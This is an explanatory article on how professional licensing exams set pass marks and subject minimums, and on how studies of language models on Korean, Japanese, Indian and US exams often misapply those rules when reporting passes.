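# Testing language models on national professional licensing exams: pass marks, subject minimums and average accuracy

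## What licensing exams are and how pass marks are set

A licensing exam is one that the law requires a person to pass, usually along with meeting other requirements, before practising a profession. Physicians, nurses, lawyers and accountants sit such exams in many countries. Each exam has an official rule for deciding from a candidate's answers whether they pass or fail.

In recent years, researchers have given licensing exams to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These exams are appealing as tests because experts wrote the questions and an official answer key already exists. Most of these studies report accuracy, the share of items (scored questions) that a model answered correctly. Fewer apply the official pass rule. Many pass rules require a minimum score in every subject as well as a sufficient total, so a model can have high accuracy and still fail. How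 much such a failure matters depends on what the rule is for and how its thresholds were set.

### What a licence is for

Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, give public protection as the main reason for licensing. A patient cannot easily tell a competent surgeon from an incompetent one, and by the time the difference shows, the harm may be permanent. A public authority therefore checks competence before granting a licence. It usually requires a course of education and a period of supervised work as well as the exam, so the exam is not meant to establish competence on its own.

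A pass also means only that the candidate has reached the minimum level for entering the profession. According to Margolis and colleagues, licensing scores are not designed to predict success on the job or to separate the good from the very good among those who qualify. Employers and universities with more applicants than places need a test that does separate them, and an item that nearly everyone answers correctly contributes little to such a test. A licensing exam can reasonably keep that item if every practitioner ought to know the answer. It can also pass almost everyone, as the Korean nursing exam did in each year from 2021 to 2023, when more than 94% of candidates passed.

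Collections of medical exam questions for testing language models mix licensing exams with entrance exams. The widely used MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, as Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *KokushiMD-10*. Those exams rank applicants and don't grant licences, so a model's accuracy on them may be informative about its medical knowledge but doesn't show that it passed or failed a licensing exam.

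### How experts set a pass mark

The pass mark is the lowest total score that counts as a pass, and standard setting is the procedure experts use to decide what it should be. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, say there is no true mark for even a perfect panel to find. Equally qualified judges have different opinions, so a different panel will probably set a different mark.

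Licensing bodies most often set pass marks with the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. The organisers recruit a panel of people who know both the subject and the candidates. The panel first describes the minimally competent candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. Fabrey, Dwyer and colleagues (2018), in *Standard Setting Overview for Credentialing Programs*, suggest exercises for this, such as listing the tasks that a newly qualified person must handle without supervision.

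Each judge then works through the exam and estimates, for every item, the probability that this candidate would answer it correctly. Judges who dislike probabilities can picture 100 such candidates and say how many would get the item right. Suppose a judge says 80 for one item, 55 for the next and 35 for the one after. The expected score on those three items is 0.80 + 0.55 + 0.35 = 1.7 points. The sum over the whole exam is that judge's pass mark, and the panel's mark is usually the average over judges. With $J$ judges, $n$ items and $p_{ij}$ for judge $j$'s estimate on item $i$:

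$$\text{pass mark} = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_{ij}$$

In most modern versions ("modified Angoff"), the judges discuss their disagreements and rate the items again, often after seeing how real candidates did on them. The pass mark is meant to be the score that a minimally competent candidate gets on average, so even if every estimate is right, about half of the candidates at exactly that level will fail.

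The estimates are hard to make. Judges may expect too much of a beginner if they qualified decades ago, or too little if they do not realise how intensively candidates prepare. Ahn and Ahn (2007), in *Reconsidering the Cut Score of Korean National Medical Licensing Examination*, call the original task practically impossible. Many panels therefore want to check the estimates against actual candidates' scores.

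In the Hofstee method, each judge gives the lowest and highest pass marks and the lowest and highest failure rates they would accept for the exam as a whole. The organisers average these answers and compare them with the real distribution of scores. If the panel would accept a mark between 55 and 70 and a failure rate between 5% and 20%, the organisers plot failure rate against pass mark and draw a straight line from the lowest mark and highest failure rate (55, 20%) to the highest mark and lowest failure rate (70, 5%). On the same graph, they draw a curve showing the percentage of candidates who would fail at each mark. The pass mark is where the line and the curve cross. In this example, if 10% of candidates scored below 65, the pass mark would be 65.

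The panel's pass mark is normally a recommendation to the board that runs the exam, and the board has to weigh two kinds of mistake. According to Margolis and colleagues, passing an incompetent candidate harms society, while failing a competent one harms the candidate. Raising the mark reduces wrong passes but increases wrong fails. Most people would accept that trade for airline pilots. Boards are not supposed to let the labour market influence the mark, but Margolis and colleagues cite Millman's 1989 finding that licensing bodies often lowered it when practitioners were in short supply.

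### The Korean nursing exam

Some pass marks were fixed by rule rather than set by a panel. Korea's national health exams have traditionally required 60% of the total points and 40% in each subject. Ahn and Ahn trace this rule to the Japanese colonial period and find no educational reasoning behind it. They also show that with a fixed mark, the pass rate shifts with the difficulty of the exam. About 95% of candidates passed the physician exam in a typical year, but only about 85% did in 2001 and 2003, and about 70% in 1995 and 1996. Changes in graduates' competence are unlikely to explain such large, brief drops.

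In *Proposal for setting a passing score for the Korean Nursing Licensing Examination*, Park, Yim and colleagues (2025) asked a panel of 17 faculty members what pass mark they would choose instead of 60%. They used the 2021, 2022 and 2023 exams, each with 295 items in eight subjects. The panel agreed on a description of the minimally competent nurse, practised on some of the items and completed three rounds of modified Angoff ratings, followed by a Hofstee exercise.

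To reduce the judges' work, the researchers used a formula for items that at least 90% of real candidates had answered correctly. They set the estimate at 80% of the actual rate, so an item that 95% got right counted as 0.76. They chose 80% because it came closest to the panel's own ratings. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to save time, but it isn't an independent check on whether the panel was too strict.

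| Exam | Existing mark | Angoff, all subjects | Hofstee, all subjects | Angoff, nursing subjects | Angoff, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 60 | 65.3 | 65 | 65.5 | 61.7 |
| 2022 | 60 | 66.5 | 67 | 66.8 | 61.5 |
| 2023 | 60 | 67.5 | 69 | 67.8 | 62.9 |

*Pass marks out of 100, from Park and colleagues.*

The new marks are higher than the old one every year. A candidate would need between 193 and 200 correct answers instead of 177. Many candidates score in that range, so the 2022 pass rate would have dropped from 96.6% to 92.5%, or by roughly a thousand people out of 24,172. The Hofstee marks agree well with the Angoff marks, which Park and colleagues take as confirmation. This is fairly weak confirmation, because the same people supplied both sets of judgments, one right after the other.

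The panel expected less of beginners in health and medical laws than in nursing, and its Angoff marks for the legal subject were 3.8 to 5.3 points lower. Even so, only 82.1% to 88.6% of candidates would have reached the legal mark, compared with 90.5% to 94.2% for the nursing subjects. Korea plans to merge the eight subjects into two, nursing and law, by 2028, and Park and colleagues conclude that each will need its own mark. The law figures are based on only 20 items a year, and the panel had one specialist in the subject.

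Other Korean trials produced still higher pass marks, or marks that varied with the method. Yim and Shin (2020), in *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, ran an Angoff panel on two mock nursing exams and got marks of 74.4 and 76.8. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of standard-setting methods for the Korean Radiological Technologist Licensing Examination*, had six professors apply four methods to a single 250-item exam. The Angoff method gave 71.27 and the Hofstee method 62. The Ebel method, in which judges sort items by difficulty and relevance and estimate a success rate for each group, gave 62.2. The bookmark method, in which judges go through the items from easiest to hardest and mark the point where the borderline candidate would start to fail, gave 64.49. A candidate who scored 65% would have failed under the Angoff method and passed under the other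 three. The same applies to a language model, so a pass by a point or two might have been a fail under another method.

### Combining subjects into one decision

An exam with several subjects needs a rule for how the subject scores count towards a pass. Under a compensatory rule, strength in one subject can make up for weakness in another, so a candidate might pass with 60% overall regardless of the score in each subject. A conjunctive rule sets several conditions that candidates must meet, such as 60% overall and at least 40% in every subject. Under relative grading, a set number or share of the best candidates pass, such as the top 1,000, instead of everyone above a fixed score.

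Zieky and Perie illustrate the difference between compensatory and conjunctive rules with a mathematics test that has pass marks of 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra. A student who scores 20 in geometry and 36 in algebra has a total of 56, the sum of the two pass marks. The student passes under a compensatory rule, which lets the algebra score make up for the geometry score, but fails under a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass in each part.

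A regulator may want the stricter version because a subject minimum, the lowest score allowed in a single subject whatever the total, stops a candidate from offsetting a gap in one subject with high scores in others. Zieky and Perie give the example of a language test, where excellent reading should not make up for an inability to speak. Similarly, a nursing licence covers the whole field, and a nurse's high score in psychiatric nursing does not help a sick child. This reasoning supports having minimums but does not justify any particular number. Korea seems to have inherited its 40% along with the rest of the colonial-era rule.

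Subject minimums also have a drawback: a candidate can fail because of their least reliable score. Scores in short subjects vary more by chance. A candidate with a 50% chance of answering each item correctly should clear a 40% minimum. If the items are independent, this candidate would still miss it about 13% of the time in a subject with 20 items, the length of the Korean law section, but only about 4% of the time in one with 70, the length of adult nursing.

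Relative grading suits the purpose of licensing less well, because it fails competent people in a strong year and may pass incompetent ones in a weak year. Margolis and colleagues therefore consider standards tied to a level of performance the most appropriate for licensing. Relative grading also complicates tests of language models, because whether a model passes depends on how that year's candidates did as well as on its own score.

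### Accuracy, and three benchmarks

Accuracy ignores all of these rules, which makes it easy to compute, but it comes in two versions once a test covers several exams. Pooled accuracy divides all correct answers by all items. Averaged accuracy takes the accuracy on each exam (or subject) and then the plain mean. If exam $e$ has $n_e$ items, of which the model answers $c_e$ correctly, and there are $E$ exams, then:

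$$\text{pooled} = \frac{\sum_e c_e}{\sum_e n_e}, \qquad \text{averaged} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_e \frac{c_e}{n_e}$$

A model that gets 90% on a 288-item exam and 50% on a 109-item exam has a pooled accuracy of 79% over all items, but an average of 70% across the two exams. Both figures are correct, but pooling gives the longer exam more weight, so comparing one study's pooled figure with another's average is a mistake. Either figure may also differ from the official score, since some exams give certain items more points than others.

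Much of the evidence on how models perform under official pass rules comes from three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions for comparing models. *From KMMLU-REDUX to PRO* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces KMMLU-Pro, a set of 2,822 questions from the exams for 14 Korean licences in law, accounting, valuation and medicine. Alongside accuracy, the paper reports a pass count, the number of exams that a model passes under the official rules.

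KokushiMD-10, by Liu and colleagues, covers ten Japanese health professions, from physicians and dentists to midwives and physical therapists. It contains 11,588 questions from 50 exams given from 2020 to 2024. About a fifth of the questions include images.

*JMed48k* (Xun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Japanese material to eleven professions by adding clinical laboratory technologists. The full collection has 48,862 questions from 2005 to 2025, and the evaluation set has 12,484 scored items from five recent years per profession. Its overall accuracy is an average over professions, so the 543 items for public health nurses count as much as the 1,991 for physicians. The two Japanese benchmarks draw on many of the same exam papers, so similar results for a model on both are weaker evidence than similar results on two independent tests would be.

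## Finding the official pass rule

Anyone reporting that a model passed or failed should write down the official rule before testing. Pass marks change from one sitting to the next, and many exams have several thresholds, so a tester who looks for the rule after seeing the scores can easily choose the version that gives the more interesting result. The best source is the official notice for the sitting the questions come from, because a prep school or an earlier paper may have rounded the figures or copied them from another year.

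Most rules fit on one line. If a candidate gets $x_s$ points in subject $s$, the minimum for that subject is $m_s$ and the pass mark is $c$, then the candidate passes if

$$\sum_s x_s \ge c \quad\text{and}\quad x_s \ge m_s \ \text{ for every subject } s.$$

Under relative grading, $c$ is the lowest score among the candidates who pass, so nobody knows it until marking is over. The tester also needs to note which papers count towards the total and how many points each carries.

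Japan's exam for judicial scriveners, who handle property registrations and prepare court documents, requires candidates to meet an overall pass mark and three separate minimums. In 2025 a candidate needed 255 of 350 points overall, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice (2025), in *Pass Marks for the Judicial Scrivener Written Examination*. The candidate also needed at least 78 of 105 on the morning multiple-choice paper, 72 of 105 on the afternoon one and 70 of 140 on the written questions. Scoring exactly the three minimums gives 220 points, which is 35 too few. A candidate who scores 105, 71 and 100 has 276 points but still fails, because the afternoon score is one point below the minimum.

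| Exam | Total needed | Minimum in each part | Does rank matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most Korean licences | 60% on average | 40% in every subject | In some first rounds |
| Korean judicial scrivener, first round | No fixed mark | 40% in every subject | Yes |
| Korean lawyer, 2026 | 889.11 of 1,660 | 40% in every subject | Yes |
| Indian chartered accountant | 50% in each group of papers | 40% in every paper | No |
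| Japanese judicial scrivener, 2025 | 255 of 350 | 78 of 105, 72 of 105, 70 of 140 | No rank condition in the notice |
| US medical licensing exam, Step 2 CK | Scaled score of 218 | None | No |
| US Uniform Bar Exam | Scaled score of 260 to 270 of 400, depending on the state | None | No |

The two American exams use scaled scores. The organisers convert the number of correct answers into a score that corrects for differences in difficulty between versions of an exam. A score of 218 on Step 2 CK, the clinical knowledge part of the medical exam, should therefore represent the same ability on every version. A tester with a set of practice questions doesn't have the conversion. The medical exam's organisers say only that passing usually takes about 60% correct answers, so a model with 62% may or may not have passed. The pass mark for the bar exam also varies by state, and a score of 265 is enough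 in Minnesota but not in New York.

### The lawyer's mark in KMMLU-Pro

Hong and colleagues were more careful about pass rules than most researchers. For 12 of the 14 licences in KMMLU-Pro, they require at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average. For judicial scriveners, they require only the 40% subject minimum. For the bar exam, which uses relative grading, they converted the usual cut-off of about 900 out of 1,660 points to 54.22% and applied that percentage to the benchmark's 150 multiple-choice questions.

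A total of 900 points is a reasonable estimate of the pass mark, which was 905.55 in 2019 and 900.29 in 2020, according to the Korean legal news site LawFact (2019, 2020). However, multiple-choice questions carry only 375 of the exam's 1,660 points, or 22.6%, according to the *Notice of the 12th Bar Examination* from Korea's Ministry of Justice (2022). Of these, 100 are in public law, 100 in criminal law and 175 in civil law. Candidates earn the other 1,285 points by analysing cases and drafting documents from a case file. The split in public law is the same in the ministry's notice for the 2026 exam.

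A model that answered every multiple-choice question correctly would have 375 points and would need 525 more to pass, or 41% of the points on the written papers. A model that scored exactly 54.22% on multiple choice would have 203 points and would need another 697, or about 54% of the points on the written papers. The benchmark's threshold therefore matches the official one only for a model that does equally well on both kinds of paper. Hong and colleagues left the written papers out, so they couldn't check whether this was the case. Their result for the lawyer's licence is best read as a score above 54.22% on the multiple-choice part, which is useful to know but isn't a pass.

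### Quotas

The Korean bar exam's pass mark changes from year to year because the authorities choose how many people will pass. A candidate with 895 points would have passed in 2026 but failed in 2020. Two months before the 2024 exam, the ministry's notice set the number of passes at about 1,730. In 2026, 1,714 of 3,364 candidates passed. According to the ministry's results announcement of April 2026, the factors its committee considered included the exam results, earlier pass rates, the supply of lawyers, the number of lawyers in other countries and the size of the economy. The labour market is therefore an official criterion, although standard setting is supposed to exclude it.

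Quotas also affect Korean exams that appear to have fixed pass marks. Candidates for accountant, patent attorney and judicial scrivener first sit a multiple-choice round, and only those who pass go on to the written round. KMMLU-Pro contains only multiple-choice questions, so at most it can show whether a model would pass the first round. In all three professions, meeting the minimums only makes a candidate eligible. The organisers then rank eligible candidates by total score and pass the highest scorers until the quota is filled.

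A scrivener candidate who later passed recalls, on the site of the prep school Conects, failing an earlier first round with an average of 59 when the pass mark was 59.5. One person's recollection on a commercial site is weak evidence, but the reported pass mark conflicts with the rule in KMMLU-Pro, under which an average of 59 passes as long as no subject is below 40%.

Accountants also face a quota at the final stage. Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the government set a minimum of 1,150 successful candidates for 2026, down 50 from the year before, while hundreds of new accountants had no training place. *1,150 Pass Final CPA Exam* (Financial News, 2026) reported that 1,150 of 4,368 candidates passed. The exact match with the minimum suggests that rank decided the last places.

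At least four of KMMLU-Pro's 14 pass-or-fail verdicts use a rule that is more lenient than the real one or otherwise different from it. This could affect the pass count of 12 for Hong and colleagues' best model. Where the organisers publish the cut-off for the sitting, a tester can fix the problem fairly easily by comparing the model's score with it. The tester can treat the cut-off as fixed, because one extra candidate among thousands would hardly change it.

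The pass rule has to come from the right sitting, because pass marks can change. Japan's accountancy exam has a multiple-choice round twice a year. Candidates needed 75% in the first 2026 sitting, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Summary of Results, First Multiple-Choice Examination, 2026*, but 70% in the second, according to the agency's summary for that sitting. The pass mark for the multiple-choice part of Japan's bar exam fell from 93 of 175 points in 2024 to 81 in 2025, according to the justice ministry's results for those years.

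The accountancy rule also has a subject minimum, but a score below 40% in one subject fails a candidate only if the candidate also ranks in about the bottom third. In the second sitting, the average score in financial accounting was 39.6%, so a flat 40% minimum would have been severe, but no candidate failed because of the actual clause. A benchmark that recorded the rule as "70% overall and 40% in every subject" could fail a model that the Japanese authorities would pass.

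### Indian chartered accountancy

*Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (Gupta, Singhania and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on objective questions from 14 papers of the Indian chartered accountancy exams. The Intermediate and Final levels, which follow a Foundation level, each have two groups of three papers. The study states the correct pass thresholds, 40% in each paper and 50% in the group, but it mostly discusses accuracy and doesn't apply them. Applying them to the scores in its appendix gives the following results.

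| Model | Average of the three levels | Intermediate 1 | Intermediate 2 | Final 1 | Final 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.31% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| GPT-4o | 54.29% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.91% | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Phi-4 | 49.95% | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.79% | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Mistral Large | 44.52% | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

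*Group results calculated from the paper scores in Gupta and colleagues.*

No model would have qualified, despite the word "acing" in the paper's title. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o averaged more than 50% at every level, but both got 20% in Intermediate taxation, where the minimum is 40%. Ranking the models by groups passed also gives a different order from ranking them by average. Llama 3.1 405B passed two groups and GPT-4o only one, although GPT-4o's average was 4.5 points higher. Mistral Large got at least 40% in every paper of the first Final group but failed the group because it averaged 47%, below the required 50%.

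All six models failed indirect tax under the 40% threshold used by Gupta and colleagues, who describe only two of them as failing. GPT-4o scored highest, at 33.33%.

These verdicts are rough because the Intermediate and Final scores mostly move in steps of about 7 points. That implies around 15 questions per paper, so a single answer can decide whether a model clears 40%. The accuracy formula also counts only attempted questions, whereas a blank in a real exam earns nothing. GPT-4o would still have failed with one more correct answer in indirect tax, because its average for that group was only 43%.

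### Missing rules and the 60% line

Articles often leave it unclear whether a model passed an exam. Zong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models in Worldwide Medical Exams*, built a database called MedExamLLM from 193 articles. Each of its 709 entries records how one model did on one exam. The model passed in 200 entries and failed in 206. In the other 303 (42.7%), the article did not clearly state whether the model had passed.

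Some of those omissions are reasonable. The database covers specialty exams and question banks as well as licensing exams, and a question bank may not have a pass mark. But enough verdicts are missing to change how well a model appears to do. GPT-4 has 131 passes, 23 failures and 108 entries without a verdict. Its pass rate is 85% if those 108 entries are left out, 50% if they are all counted as failures and 91% if they are all counted as passes. All 32 entries for exams in Spanish lack a verdict, so they can't be used to compare pass rates between languages.

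Reviewers sometimes deal with this by applying one pass mark to every exam. In *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) combined 120 evaluations from 41 studies, pooled each model's accuracy across exams and compared it with 60%. Thirteen of the 16 models scored above 60%. The abstract refers to ten exam systems, but the list of studies includes 14 different exams.

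A 60% pass mark is a fair approximation for the American exam but not for some others. Poland's final medical exam has a pass mark of 56%, so GPT-3.5's pooled accuracy of 56.3% could be enough to pass there. In Japan, a model could score above 60% and still fail, because candidates must also get at least 80% on a separate block of essential questions and avoid choosing too many dangerous answers.

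Pooling results across countries creates a further problem because accuracy varies between exams. Kasagga and colleagues found that, after adjusting for the model, accuracy was about 7 points lower on the Japanese exam than on the American one, nearly 15 points lower on the Iranian exam and 7 points higher on the Peruvian one. A model with a pooled accuracy of 65% could plausibly be above 60% in one country and below it in another. Their figures are good evidence that newer models know more medicine than older ones, but they don't show how many of the exams each model passed.

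*Performance of large language models in the Chinese National Medical Licensing Examinations* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, uses the same shortcut. It applies a 60% pass mark throughout, on the grounds that this is the most common criterion. That mark is correct for the physician exam, where passing requires 360 of 600 points. But the review also includes an entrance exam for postgraduate medicine, where applicants compete for places and 60% has no special status.

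Outside licensing, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Master Construction Management (CM)?*, compared two models with a 70% threshold on four American certification exams. They explain that 70% is the common pass mark for two of the exams, while the mark for the other two varies with the difficulty of each version. The lowest score on any exam was 78%, so the models may well have passed all four, but the study gives no official mark to confirm this for the two exams whose mark varies.

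### GPT-4 and the bar exam percentile

A percentile compares the model with human candidates instead of applying the pass rule. In the best-known example, OpenAI announced when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 that the model had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and colleagues reported a nearly identical 297 in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. Both scores are well above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam.

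Eric Martínez examined GPT-4's percentile in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). Most new law graduates sit the exam in July, and many February candidates are retaking it after failing in July. Martínez found that a score of 298 is near the 90th percentile among February candidates in Illinois, who do considerably worse than candidates in general, but at a lower percentile in the other groups he compared.

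| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | On the written part |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th | Not estimated |
| July candidates | About 68th | About 48th |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

*Estimates from Martínez.*

The score is the same in every row. Each comparison group is valid, but each supports a different claim. The candidates who passed are the right group for comparing GPT-4 with newly qualified lawyers. Against them, it was about average overall and weak on the written part. To most readers, "top 10% of test takers" suggested a much stronger result. On exams with relative grading, such as the Korean bar exam, the tester can't choose the comparison group, because the official one is everyone who sat the exam that year.

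Unlike the percentile, Martínez's other criticism is relevant to whether GPT-4 passed. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but objected that the graders of the written answers had not followed the official procedure, which makes the total of 298 less certain than it looks.

Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4. OpenAI's o1 scored 95.4% in Kasagga and colleagues' pooled medical results, compared with 82.7% for GPT-4. The American bar examiners planned to start replacing the Uniform Bar Exam in July 2026 with a redesigned exam that has its own score scale. A tester who wants a percentile for a current model will therefore need new data on human candidates.

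## Rebuilding the exam for a language model

An official pass mark applies to one exam paper, with a fixed set of questions and marking scheme. Researchers rarely test language models on that exact paper. They usually convert a PDF into text, drop the questions that cause trouble, ask for answers in a form that a program can read, and count the correct ones. Any of these steps can make the pass mark easier or harder to reach.

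### Damaged and missing items

Converting a PDF introduces errors. Xun and colleagues made more than 26,700 corrections while building JMed48k. About 92% were mechanical, such as renaming image files or putting answer options in a standard order, but 55 fixed the recorded answer. Without those 55, a model's correct answers could have been marked wrong.

Copying questions from websites is riskier than taking them from official exam papers. Hong and colleagues found errors in 7.66% of the test questions in KMMLU, an earlier Korean benchmark built from websites. Some questions referred to a missing table or figure, and 42 gave away the answer. The error rate is approximate because GPT-4o did most of the flagging. For KMMLU-Pro, the researchers used the official PDFs and hired 23 annotators to check the converted text.

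They also removed some material on purpose:

- questions with images, unless the annotators could put the image into words
- questions for which more than one answer was acceptable
- the later rounds of exams, which require written answers

Describing an image in words can make a question easier. If a physician has to find a fracture on an X-ray, a description that mentions the fracture removes the main difficulty.

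Dropping questions with several acceptable answers has a smaller effect, but a real candidate would have earned the points for any of those answers. Xun and colleagues kept 95 such questions in their evaluation set and gave credit for any accepted answer. They left out 93 others because the health ministry had withdrawn them or not settled on a usable answer.

Withdrawn questions can decide a close result. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and a pass mark of 60, and the authorities give everyone the points for two withdrawn questions. A candidate who answers 58 of the other 98 correctly passes with exactly 60. A benchmark that drops the two questions would give the same candidate 59.2%, which is a fail. The 93 questions missing from JMed48k are less than 1% of the total, so this matters only for scores very close to the pass mark.

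Removing questions distorts subject minimums more, because the removed questions may come mostly from one subject. In a subject with 20 questions, a candidate needs 8 correct answers to reach 40%. If a tester drops five image questions from that subject, 6 correct answers out of 15 are enough. A model that gets those 6 right but would have answered only one of the image questions correctly passes the minimum, although it would have failed with 7 out of 20 on the full paper.

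### Leaving out the images

Questions with images are the largest group of items missing from most medical benchmarks. Xun and colleagues tested them separately from text-only questions, so their results show how much a text-only test can overstate a model's score. GPT-5 answered 92.9% of the text-only dentistry questions correctly, but only 69.3% of those with images.

| Exam | Items with images | GPT-5, text-only | GPT-5, with images | GPT-5, all items | Median pass mark |
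|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentist | 43.7% | 92.9% | 69.3% | 82.6% | 65.0% |
| Physician | 28.5% | 97.9% | 92.3% | 96.3% | 73.7% |
| Pharmacist | 25.0% | 96.1% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 62.3% |
| Occupational therapist | 9.7% | 96.0% | 59.4% | 92.4% | 60.2% |
| Nurse | 4.3% | 96.2% | 78.4% | 95.4% | 63.2% |

*Figures from Xun and colleagues. Pass marks are medians over five years. The physician figure leaves out the separate condition on essential questions, which the dataset does not label.*

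Whether images matter for passing depends on their share of the exam as well as on how much worse the model does on them. GPT-5 did worst on the occupational therapy images, but they make up less than a tenth of that exam and lowered its overall score by only 3.6 points. In dentistry, images lowered its score by more than 10 points.

GPT-5 scores above the median pass mark in all five exams with or without the image questions, but including them can change the result for weaker models. In dentistry, Grok 4.20 scored 77.0% on text-only questions but 62.8% on the whole exam, below the median pass mark of 65.0%. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and GLM-4.6V also scored above the pass mark on the text-only questions and below it on the whole exam.

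The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from harder topics rather than the images. Xun and colleagues examined the effect of the images by removing them from the same questions. The cause of the gap doesn't matter when deciding whether a model passes, because human candidates have to answer the questions with images too.

A tester with only text results can still work out how well the model would have had to do on the missing items. If $w$ is the share of points that are missing, $a$ is the model's score on the rest and $c$ is the pass mark, all as fractions, then the model needs a score on the missing items of at least

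$$r = \frac{c - (1-w)\,a}{w}.$$

The model reaches the total regardless of how it does on the missing items if $r$ is zero or negative, and can't reach it if $r$ is above 1. For GPT-5 in nursing, $r$ is well below zero, so its text-only result is enough to reach the total. In dentistry, GPT-5 needs to get 29% of the image items right if all items are worth the same, and it scores well above that.

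The formula casts doubt on one result in JMed48k. DeepSeek-R1 can't process images, but Xun and colleagues report that it passed all 55 exams, as GPT-5 did. Its scores for the whole exam are identical to its text-only scores, so the calculation seems to have left out the image items instead of counting them as wrong. To reach 65% in dentistry, DeepSeek-R1 would have needed to answer about 51% of the image items correctly without seeing the images, while Claude Sonnet 4 got 48.8% right with them. If the missing answers counted as wrong, as Xun and colleagues say they do for other models, DeepSeek-R1 would score about 43% in dentistry and 65% in medicine, both below the median pass marks.

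### Partial credit in the Japanese bar exam

Even if a tester keeps every question, changing the answer format or the marking scheme can make a model's score impossible to compare with the pass mark. For example, many questions in the multiple-choice paper of the Japanese bar exam ask candidates to judge several linked statements. One gives three statements about constitutional rights in criminal procedure. Candidates write 1 for each correct statement and 2 for each incorrect one, and the right answer is 2, 1, 2.

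In *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, Shin (2026) tested models on the 2024 exam paper under its original marking scheme. The exam paper is worth 175 points: 50 for constitutional law, 75 for civil law and 50 for criminal law. Candidates needed 93 points overall and at least 40% in each subject, which is 20, 30 and 20 points respectively.

When a question has three or more linked judgments, a candidate loses 2 points for one mistake and the rest for a second. If five judgments are worth 4 points together, a candidate earns 4 points for getting all five right, 2 for four and none for three, although three is 60% of the judgments.

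Other researchers have simplified these questions. JBE-QA, a dataset that Zhihan Cao and colleagues released in 2025, splits them into 2,770 separate true/false statements. This makes scoring easy and shows which statements a model gets wrong, but the official pass mark no longer applies. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its expected score on the five-statement question is

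$$4p^5 + 2 \cdot 5p^4(1-p).$$

With $p = 0.8$, this is 2.13 points, or 53% of the maximum, almost exactly the 2024 pass mark of 53.1% of all points. With $p = 0.7$, the model earns only 35% on questions like this one, far below the pass mark. A tester who compared its 70% accuracy on true/false statements directly with the 53% pass mark would see a comfortable pass. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the exact figures would differ.

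Shin tested whether training on separate statements prepares a model for the real exam. Shin trained one copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on JBE-QA and another on the 2019 to 2023 exam papers in their original format. The full dataset, including the 2024 test paper, has only 460 questions.

In some versions, the same model then received the question again with its first answer and an instruction to change that answer only if it was clearly wrong. Shin ran every version three times.

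| Version of GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Points of 175 | Constitutional | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Needed to pass* | – | *93* | *20* | *30* | *20* |
| Untrained | 40.4% | 67.0 | 8.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 |
| Untrained, with examples and self-checking | 41.6% | 76.3 | 9.7 | 36.7 | 30.0 |
| Trained on true/false statements | 37.7% | 64.0 | 8.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| The same, with self-checking | 42.3% | 80.7 | 21.0 | 32.7 | 27.0 |
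| Trained on the original format | 46.8% | 92.3 | 20.3 | 42.0 | 30.0 |
| The same, with self-checking | 49.4% | 94.7 | 22.3 | 42.3 | 30.0 |

*Averages of three runs, from Shin.*

Only the last version passed on average. Its three runs scored between 94 and 96 points, and Shin reports the best score in the introduction. Without self-checking, the model trained on the original format averaged just under the pass mark, and its best run scored exactly 93.

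The successful model got only 49.4% of the questions completely right. It passed with 54% of the total points because partly correct answers earned points and questions carry different numbers of points. A tester who compared accuracy with the pass mark would have recorded a fail. Accuracy doesn't reliably rank the models either. Shin also built a chain of four copies of the model, which picked out relevant past questions, filtered them, extracted legal principles and then answered. The chain had almost the same accuracy as the untrained model, 40.3%, but earned 8.7 points more. That was still 16.6 points less than a single copy of the same trained model.

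The untrained model would have failed even with a much higher total, because it got 8 points in constitutional law and needed 20.

Training on true/false statements left the model at 64.0 points, slightly below where it started, while training on the original format raised its score by about 25 points. Shin concludes that a model needs practice in judging the statements together. The results support keeping the original format, but they don't show that JBE-QA is a poor measure of legal knowledge, because the model trained on JBE-QA had to answer in a format it had never practised. In one case, it gave a four-digit answer to a question with three statements.

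Format may also explain some of the very low scores in constitutional law. Marking statements at random on a three-statement question worth 3 points earns 25% on average, but the untrained model earned 16% in the subject. Guessing earns less on some other types of question, so this comparison is only suggestive. Self-checking raised the JBE-QA model's total by 16.7 points, 13 of them in constitutional law. Self-checking provides no new legal information, so a gain this large suggests that many of the first answers were badly formatted or inconsistent. However, it barely helped the untrained model in that subject.

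All versions also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4.1 can only work through a problem in its response, so this instruction probably lowered its scores. Shin notes that models did substantially better on JBE-QA when they could write out their reasoning. The untrained model's 67.0 is therefore a poor estimate of the best that GPT-4.1 could do.

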